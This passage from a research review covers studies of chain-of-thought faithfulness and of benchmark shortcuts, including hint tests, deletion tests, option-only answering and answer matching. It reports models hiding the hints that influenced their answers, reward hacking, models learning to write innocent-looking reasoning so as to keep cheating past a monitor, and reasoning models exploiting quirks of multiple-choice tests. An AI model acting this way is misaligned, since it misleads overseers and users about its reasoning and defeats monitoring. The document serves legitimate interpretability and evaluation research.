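|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 140 million parameters | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |
| BART, 400 million | +2.0 | – | – |
| GPT-2, 345 million | +3.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | +3.6 | – | −2.0 |
| T5, 220 million | – | −2.0 | −2.6 |
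| T5, 770 million | – | – | – |

Explanations helped BART and GPT-2 when training examples were scarce. With more examples, the benefit disappeared or became a loss, so a model could learn to write explanations while depending more on artefacts. Larger models generally gained more or lost less than smaller ones of the same type. The effects were modest, and there were only 333 hard SNLI items, although the researchers averaged each result over five training runs.

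On HANS, learning to explain lowered the smaller T5's score by up to 4.6 points. It raised the larger GPT-2's score by two to three points, but from a baseline of about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On CommonsenseQA, most changes on hard items were no larger than the random variation between runs. The clearest change was a 3.7-point gain for the smaller T5 with 1,000 examples.

Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ludan and colleagues whose title states a more favourable result, *Explanation-based finetuning makes models more robust to spurious cues*.

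Ross and colleagues suggest several reasons for the variation, most of them untested. SNLI has 3,496 of the statistical cues they looked for and CommonsenseQA has 43, so there may have been less for explanations to correct in CommonsenseQA. T5 had also learned from a different mix of tasks before this training, which may explain its different results.

The researchers tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. With 1,000 SNLI examples, the larger BART gained 2.0 points on hard items from the original explanations but lost 2.5 when the explanations were shuffled among the examples, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more text to write.

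ECQA allowed a finer comparison because its explanations of the right and wrong options can be used separately. For a question about where to get a dog, the explanation of the right option describes a pet store, while the explanation of the wrong ones includes the fact that a rug is a floor covering. With 1,000 examples, training on explanations of the right option raised the larger BART's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points. Training on explanations of the wrong options lowered it by 3.7 points, or by 1.7 points when they were cut to the same length as those of the right option. Ross and colleagues suspect that explanations help more when they stay close to the subject of the right answer.

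## 2022–2026: reasoning written out before the answer

Most models in the earlier experiments learned from thousands of human explanations, and many explained an answer only after giving it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues got much larger models to write their reasoning before the answer by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. They called this written reasoning a chain of thought.

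In one worked example for the benchmark StrategyQA, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The worked answer is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than that of water, so it would float and the answer is no. The model then receives a new question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and answers in the same style, stating the dates it needs.

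### Text that helps produce the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. Once the model has written that a pear is less dense than water, that fact is part of the input for its answer.

Wei and colleagues used math word problems to test whether the reasoning had to come before the answer. When the worked examples put the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning. Examples that replaced the reasoning with a row of dots didn't help either. The gain therefore depended on writing the steps in words before answering. It appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they gave only the answer.

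Wei and colleagues describe the chain of thought as "an interpretable window" that suggests how a model might have reached its answer, though they leave open which computations the answer depends on. They read 50 chains from Google's LaMDA model that ended in a right answer, and found 48 logically and mathematically correct. A correct chain may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

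Developers later trained models to reason at length without worked examples. In the simplest version, the model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one such model. Because training rewards right answers, it favours any text that leads to them, whether or not that text describes how the model reached them.

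A model can answer "no" to the pear question by using the density it has just written down, or by going straight from the question to the answer because it already associates pears with floating. The written reasoning may be the same in both cases.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so a researcher can delete a fact from it and let the model answer again, which wasn't possible with the question about rubbing sticks together. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran such deletion tests on an AI assistant with 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

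Their first test, early answering, has three steps:

1. The model writes 100 chains of thought for each multiple-choice question. They average four sentences.
2. A program cuts each chain after every sentence, and also removes it completely.
3. The model answers from each shortened chain, and the researchers record how often it gives the same answer as with the full one.

The area over the curve summarises the results. Suppose the model gives its final answer 50% of the time with no reasoning, then 60%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the time after one, two, three and four sentences of reasoning. The area above that curve is about 0.26. If the model always gave its final answer, even with no reasoning, the area would be 0.

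In a second test, another model inserts a mistake into one sentence, and the assistant continues from there. One question asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence replaced 24% with 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

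These are the results for five of the eight benchmarks. A higher area means that the answer depended more on the text.

| Benchmark | Area, early answering | Area, inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
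| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and both sets of school science questions. Those science questions require knowledge the text does not state, so a written explanation seemed most necessary for them, yet the assistant could usually answer them without one. On LogiQA, the chain of thought often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so an answer can depend on written reasoning without benefiting much from it.

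Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. One likely cause is that more capable models need the written steps less.

Written reasoning can be accurate even if the model's answer depends little on it. A model may settle on "no" because it has already connected pears with low density, then write down that connection. Lanham and colleagues accept that whether reasoning is produced before or after the conclusion doesn't determine whether it is faithful.

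Two further tests were designed to detect whether the written reasoning helped in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the reasoning with strings of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the assistant wasn't merely benefiting from the extra computation that longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against information being hidden in the phrasing. In later work, meaningless tokens did improve accuracy, particularly in models trained to use them, so the result with dots may not hold for every model.

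Researchers still use these tests. *CASE* (2026) turns the dots into a measure of dependence by counting how often the answer changes when they replace the reasoning:

$$\text{FT} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{FT}} \neq \hat{y}_i\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer given after the full reasoning, and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{FT}}$ is the answer given after the dots. A score of 0.3 means 30% of the answers changed.

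### Planting a cue in the prompt

Cutting the written reasoning can show that an answer depends on it, but cannot reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for such influences in 2023 by adding their own to the prompts. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right one was always in the same position, such as (B). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (B) for the new question too. In another version, the prompt suggested an answer.

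Researchers deliberately introduced an artefact by putting the correct option in the same position in every example, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options without mentioning this pattern, so their written reasoning did not show the shortcut they had used.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in 2025. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

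### Hint tests on newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions from the same two benchmarks, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

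| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags beside the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

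The sixth hint moved the wrong option to position (A) and influenced only 186 answers, so Young left it out of this comparison. The overall rate was 69.7%, but rates for individual models varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters in use explained almost none of this variation.

Young also searched for words from the hints in the reasoning and in the final response shown to the user. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short response leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who reads only the response gets a less complete explanation.

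Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found much lower rates. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. GPT-5.2 did so in 2.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. But Mehta also counted questions where the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the design matters.

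| Experiment | Which cases count | How the hint is detected | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Answers influenced by the hint | Judgement by a language model | 39% |
| Young | Answers influenced by the hint | Judgement by a language model | 74.8% |
| Mehta | All questions with a hint | Keyword search | 32.3% |

Young attributes the gap between the first two figures to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model since 2025 and a looser standard for acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone can make as large a difference. Qwen3.5-27B's acknowledgement rate was 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 98.9% with a combination of keyword rules and three other models. These percentages are therefore poor measures of a model's general honesty, though comparisons within one experiment are more informative.

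Mehta tried two ways to make models report hints. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning raised the reporting rate only to 21.8%, a difference that chance could explain. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%, but the models also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points under this instruction, and the models followed the misleading hints more often.

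Even the 100% is hard to interpret. Mehta's keyword list includes "hint" and "notice", so a reply such as "I notice no hints here" would count as an acknowledgement. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4% of trials. They may have registered the hint, but the question was also leading.

### Four conditions for faithful reasoning

Barez and colleagues draw on the earlier hint and alteration tests to argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation of the model unless someone has verified it. They name four conditions for a faithful one:

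- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the conclusion. If "less dense than water" becomes "denser than water" and the model still answers that the pear floats, the comparison was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion rests on the written reasoning. Their example asks for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies 32 without mentioning that line, its answer rests on something else.
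- **Completeness:** the text includes every critical cause of the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logical correctness.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, but also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. Jacovi and Goldberg had already noted that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should show the mistake.

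Models can fail these conditions even when the prompt contains no hint. For example, a model may miscalculate the third side of the triangle as 16, then use 13 in the next step without correcting the earlier one. Its answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps. A model may also leave out a method it used, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying digits.

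To find out how far researchers rely on chains of thought, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mentioned the technique in their abstracts. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and sorted the papers into five levels, from no claim about interpretability to dependence on the reasoning for safety. In 217 papers (21.7%), a method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning reflecting the model's computation. For instance, a researcher might diagnose a model's mistake by reading its reasoning. Among medical papers, the share was 14 of 35 (40%).

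A further 15.2% of the papers presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but didn't build anything on it. The count depends on GPT-4o, which read at most 12,000 characters of each paper, though people also checked the papers in medicine, robotics, law and finance. It measures how many papers rely on the assumption, and some of their conclusions may still be right.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put similar conditions in a form that researchers can measure. They call the prompt $P$, the chain of thought $C$ and the answer $A$:

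$$H(A \mid C)\ \text{is low}, \qquad I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0, \qquad A\ \text{depends causally on}\ C$$

The first condition, sufficiency, holds if someone who has read only the reasoning $C$ would have little uncertainty about the answer $A$, meaning that $H(A \mid C)$ is low. For example, "A pear is less dense than water" leaves little doubt about whether a pear floats. The second, completeness, holds if the prompt gives no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known. A hint in the prompt that changes the answer but not the reasoning violates this condition. The third, necessity, holds if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

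A model can acknowledge what influenced its answer more often than another model does, yet score lower on a measure of whether its written reasoning was necessary for the answer. Jia and colleagues compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. One measure of necessity prevents a model from using its reasoning when it answers and records how far the answer probabilities shift. Jia and colleagues expected a larger shift in Qwen3-8B, which reported hints more often, but found a smaller one. Another measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the text, ranked the models as expected.

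### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper, also from 2025. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model computes many things at once, and a few sentences can report only some of them, so the text may leave out the hint and still describe steps that led to the answer.

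Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and ARC Easy, using prompts that hinted at a wrong option. Some prompts said that a Stanford professor favoured it, some included it in a tag, and others marked it with black squares, which also marked the right options in the worked examples. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought in every setting did not mention the hint, which agrees with the earlier experiments. They then examined the same chains of thought in three other ways.

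One experiment replaced the written reasoning with filler, such as three dots or black squares. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares it changed in 60%. Another experiment trained the models to forget single reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the testable cases. These results show that the written steps affected the answer in many of the cases that a hint test would classify as unfaithful. They don't show whether the steps fairly explain why the model changed its answer.

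Next, they had the models answer each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains of thought would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts that followed the hint, $c$ is the number of those that mentioned it, and the average is over questions. For the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Scores for the other hints hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since models often mention the missing hint in further attempts.

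This is their weakest evidence, because more attempts raise the chance of at least one mention whenever mentions are possible. If 10 of 100 chains mention a hint, 16 attempts will include a mention about 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint. But if a hint is mentioned in only one chain in 1,000, the chance of a mention in 16 attempts is still below 2%, so its growth would look flat. Users also normally see only one chain of thought.

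The third method separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. The researchers combine questions and chains of thought from runs with and without the hint. The probabilities here are invented:

| Question | Reasoning text | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 0.35 |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 0.40 |

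Adding the hint while keeping the original text raises the probability by 0.25, which is the direct effect. Keeping the original question while swapping in the text written under the hint's influence raises it by 0.30, which is the indirect effect. In symbols,

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

where $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ and $x_h$ are the question without and with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the matching texts.

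For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three benchmarks, so part of the hint's influence came through text that didn't mention the professor. The balance between direct and indirect effects varied. The direct effect was generally larger with the tag, which gives the answer away, as one would expect if the models took the answer from the tag and then justified it. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the text written under the tag's influence made the hinted answer less likely.

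An indirect effect can have a trivial cause. If the written reasoning ends by naming option (B), it will raise the probability of (B) regardless of the reasons given before. This is the same problem as leakage in human explanations.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 chains of thought in which a hint had changed the model's answer but the text did not mention it. They gave the model the original question without the hint, added the first sentence of the chain, and had it complete the chain 100 times. Then they repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole chain, so the chain's final statement of the answer cannot account for the entire effect.

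Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for reasoning in which a hint in the prompt affects which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

The automatic judge in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments was also poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it caught only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and with forgetting on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their findings didn't change.

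The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues now cite their warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They still disagree about how serious it is when a model leaves the hint out of its reasoning. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to answer that a pear sinks, and the model writes that pears are denser than water without mentioning the hint. That false statement may have contributed to the answer, which supports Zaman and Srivastava. But a reader would conclude that the model was mistaken about pears and try to correct that, even though the model gets the density right without the hint. The omission therefore matters more than the written steps for predicting how the model will answer the next question.

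### Incomplete reasoning as a warning

Reasoning text can help people detect misconduct even when it falls well short of a full explanation. If a model writes that it will use a stolen answer key, the reader learns something important, even if the text omits other influences. Barez and colleagues accept this use and recommend that developers continue to monitor chains of thought.

Occasional mentions can be enough to catch a model that misbehaves repeatedly. If it uses the key on ten questions and independently has a one-in-four chance of mentioning it each time, the chance of at least one mention is 94%. A single chain of thought that doesn't mention the key is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

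How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on what the hint contains. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. In Young's own results, models most often acknowledged the hints about the grader and unauthorised access. Both patterns are useful for monitoring, but they make the written reasoning a biased record of what influenced the model.

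Defenders of monitoring add that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate steps. On those tasks, the text is part of the computation and is more likely to reveal a plan. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this argument, since the assistant depended on its written reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions. The argument also implies that chains of thought may be least informative on the common-sense questions that strong models can answer immediately.

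Experiments have had mixed results on whether a model's written reasoning reveals reward hacking, in which the model earns its reward without doing the intended task. Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning text could expose reward hacking in AI agents. When they also rewarded text that looked innocent to a monitor, the models learned to write such text and continued to cheat. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models trained to exploit hints mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The difference between the two findings may be partly because choosing the option named in a hint requires no plan.

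### Cues that nobody planted

A planted hint is easier to study than a natural artefact because the researcher knows what the cue is and can remove it. The hint also points to a wrong answer, so its influence is visible when the model switches to that answer. An artefact such as the length of the right option usually points to the right answer, so a model that follows it looks competent.

Most hints are sentences or labels, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B", which a model can refer to more easily than a tendency for right options to be longer. Models may therefore acknowledge hints more often than they would acknowledge artefacts. Results for the cues that most resemble artefacts support this. The models tested by Turpin and colleagues never mentioned the regular position of the right option, and nearly all the chains of thought in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment left out the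 black squares.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, studied something closer to a natural artefact. They trained small models on mathematics questions in which the question number was always the right answer. The models learned to exploit the number and performed worse without it. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the number present and wrong with it removed.

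GPT-4o had trouble identifying these shortcuts from the reasoning text, with an F1 score of 0.622 out of 1 for one model. The researchers' method, which stopped the model after each step and measured how far it had already settled on an answer, scored 0.904. Models taking the shortcut tended to settle early, while the others settled more gradually.

A model can also be confident early without taking a shortcut. Lanham and colleagues' assistant got 96% of the easy science questions right without writing out any reasoning, probably because it had already learned the answers. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult questions, where early confidence is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

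Macar and colleagues also studied how a candidate's name, rather than a deliberate hint, influenced a model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a job in information technology and decided whether to interview the candidate. Only the name changed, suggesting a Black or White man or woman. Models almost never mention a candidate's race or gender as a reason in such tasks, but the names affected which points the model raised. Some of those points made an interview less likely, such as the remark that an earlier job was more senior. Each remark might seem reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of chains of thought across names.

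The researchers could find this influence because they already suspected it and knew what to change. Checking the magnet question for an artefact requires the same kind of guess. A researcher who suspected that the model picks longer answers could shorten "a nail made of ordinary iron" to "an iron nail", lengthen "a plastic cup" to "a cup made of ordinary white plastic", and run the model again. If the model switched to the cup, its earlier statement that magnets attract iron would not have been the whole reason for its answer.

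## 2024–2026: getting the answer without the question

Another way to check the magnet question for an artefact is to hide the question and show the model only the three options. A model that picks the nail may have chosen the longest option, or it may have inferred from the materials (wood, plastic and iron) that the missing question was about magnets and answered it. Choosing by length exploits a flaw in the benchmark, whereas reconstructing the question takes much of the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test.

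The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 output only a label, so they could not show which of these had happened. Models that write out their reasoning might show it, if what they write is faithful to how they reached the answer.

### Scores from the options alone

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC (school science), MMLU and Super GPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 subjects). Each model answered with and without seeing the question, in each case with and without written reasoning. The researchers prompted the models to use "any strategy necessary".

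GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC questions right when it saw only the answer options, where guessing would give about 25%. All 12 models did well above chance. The option-only scores for five of them are below.

| Accuracy (%) | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
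| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Reasoning improved option-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped more often when the model could also see the question, but Balepur and colleagues report 27 such gains in their introduction and 25 in their results. They call the 25 gains significant, so the 27 may include small gains that chance could explain, though they don't say so. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort increased its option-only accuracy only slightly.

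Some of this success depends on prompts that allow models to guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's ARC score fell from 48.4% to 41.3% with a more standard prompt, and Balepur and colleagues found that such drops came mainly from models declining to answer.

A model that scores well from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, the models did far better with the question than without it. The more worrying cases were on Super GPQA, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question if they answered immediately. The question helped them noticeably more when they reasoned before answering.

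Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much information about the right answer the options contain, whether or not a model would normally use it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it hadn't been trained on.

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Options only (%) |
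|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options | 10 | 41 |
| Super GPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10 | 51 |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag | 25 | 93 |

On MMMU-Pro, the model reached 51% with neither the image nor the question. TruthfulQA v2 was meant to fix a flaw in the original version, where the right option was often the odd one out of four. It has only two options per question, but the trained model still picked the right one 83% of the time.

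Training matters a great deal here. Without it, the same Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compare benchmarks with different numbers of options using the formula

$$\frac{kA-1}{k-1}$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $A$ is the option-only accuracy. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. On this scale, Chandak and colleagues' trained model gets 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro. Raman and colleagues' models had no such training, and most of them got less out of MMLU-Pro's options than MMLU's. A likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro. A model that trains on thousands of items can learn to recognise machine-written options, but a model that sees one item at a time has little chance to.

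### Sorting the strategies

Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains of thought from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 to find out how models choose an answer on ARC when they see only the answer options. They found five strategies, and a single chain could include several.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | "Need energy to survive" is a universal truth |
| Rejecting false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
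| Comparing the options | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It must ask how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number in the list |

They worry only about the shallow cues. The other strategies rely on the knowledge the question was meant to test, or on skills beyond it, and students with partial knowledge use them in exams too.

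Shallow cues also worked less well. In a statistical analysis of the ARC chains, those that used one had roughly half the odds of reaching the right answer. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure. Guessing at the question made no measurable difference on either benchmark, because models did it in failed attempts too, but the guesses were more accurate in successful attempts. When a model chose the right option on ARC, its guessed question meant the same as the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

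One list of options was oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model noted that trees are the only renewable resource and aluminium is the only metal. It decided that a school test was more likely to ask about renewable resources, and chose trees.

The gap between 83% and 9% could appear either because models work out the question to reach the answer or because they choose an option first and then invent a question to fit it. Suppose a model picks "trees" because they are the only living things in the list, then writes a question with that answer. "Which of these is a renewable resource?" is an obvious candidate, so it may well match the real question. If the model had picked aluminium, it would have written a question about metals, which couldn't match a question whose answer is trees. A correct choice would therefore make a matching question much more likely even if the model chose the answer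 first.

Balepur and colleagues also cannot rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although no guess repeated the original wording exactly.

### How far the written reasoning can be trusted

The sorting depends on chains of thought that may not be faithful. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks before relying on them:

- The models usually kept the option they had chosen without reasoning.
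- GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time.
- The researchers altered 42 ARC items that the models had solved, for instance by duplicating the right option or replacing it with "banana". Each time, the model either changed its answer or mentioned the alteration.

None of these checks is very demanding. A model that picks the outlier both times will keep its answer, whatever it writes in between. GPT-5's success may show only that its reasoning names the chosen option, the leakage problem from earlier work on written explanations. The third check is more lenient than a hint test, because a model that silently changed its answer would pass. A model can also mention "banana" in a list of scientific aims far more easily than a small difference in length.

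Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness is hard to prove and treat the chains of thought as "soft evidence" of how models might succeed. This use is reasonable because a chain can suggest which cue to look for, and the researcher can then change the item to test whether that cue matters.

### The only option outside the kitchen

One of their examples does this. The ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, a chemical reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The right answer is the car engine, because burning fuel releases heat. A frying pan also gets hot, but only because something else heats it.

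Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine from the answer options without being given the question. It reasoned that the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen, and did not consider heat or chemistry.

If this account is right, the model should fail once every option belongs in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a kitchen item that also demonstrates an exothermic reaction, such as a gas stove. The model then chose another outlier, the glass bottle, and got the question wrong. The change would not make the question harder for someone who could read it, since burning gas also releases heat.

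This is better evidence than the chain of thought alone, because the changed item tested a prediction drawn from it, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers changed the right answer, so the model might have lost some other clue attached to "car engine". A tighter test would keep the engine and replace the kitchen items with others, such as a windscreen, a seat belt and a tyre. A model that had relied on the kitchen pattern would then need another basis for choosing the engine.

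The repair also follows an old exam-writing rule that all the options should be the same kind of thing. But this is one item, and the experiment doesn't show that Gemini uses the kitchen pattern when it can see the question. When Balepur and colleagues read chains of thought for the same items with the question included, they found that shallow cues normally appeared only as a final check, after the model had solved the problem. In a question about a turtle's speed, for example, one chain of thought included the remark that some of the options were too fast for a turtle.

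### Taking the options away

The most direct remedy is to remove the answer options. In answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues recommend, a model receives only the question and generates an answer in its own words. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than grading without a reference answer, because the second model doesn't have to determine whether the answer is true.

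Chandak and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics, where a program can check whether two expressions are equal. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Method of marking | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 marks free answers without a key | 0.72 |
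| Small Qwen3 model compares free answers with the key | 0.97 |

Of the errors in multiple-choice marking, 85% gave a model credit for an answer it could not produce itself. On the hardest part of GPQA, scores fell by more than 20% when models had to write their own answers, and the best model reached only 60%. Several models also changed rank.

Many questions can't be used without their options. A paper clip, for example, then becomes as good an answer to the magnet question as a nail. Chandak and colleagues kept only the MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions that were specific enough and had a single right answer. This removed more than half of them, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. Common-sense questions often have several acceptable answers, so they may be especially hard to convert. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague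 answer or several answers at once.

### Taking the right answer away

Raman and colleagues kept the options but sometimes removed the right one. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, and measured how much a model gained from the options by

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Here $A_{MC}$ is accuracy with $k$ options, and $A_{FT}$ is accuracy when the model answers in its own words. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options. If it guessed at random among four options on the rest, it would gain 10 points and score 70%. If it actually scores 85% with the options, $E$ is the extra 15 points, which must come from something in the options rather than from lucky guesses.

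Part of the gain is harmless, because a model that makes a small calculation error can still choose the nearest option. But this explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model answered correctly with the options and incorrectly without them.

Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each four-option item with "No other option is correct". They replaced the right option in a quarter of the items, removing any cue attached to it, and a wrong option in the rest. With the question hidden, reasoning models led other models by 12.63 points before this change and 5.29 points after it.

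The loss of the cues doesn't fully explain that. The reasoning models chose the new option 55.82% of the time, although it was right in only 25% of cases. Their chains of thought often described the task as a trick question and treated "none of the above" as a common answer to such questions. On the exothermic item, the new option would also stand out in a list of kitchen items. The remedy can therefore add a new cue, although a model that always chose the new option would score no better than chance.

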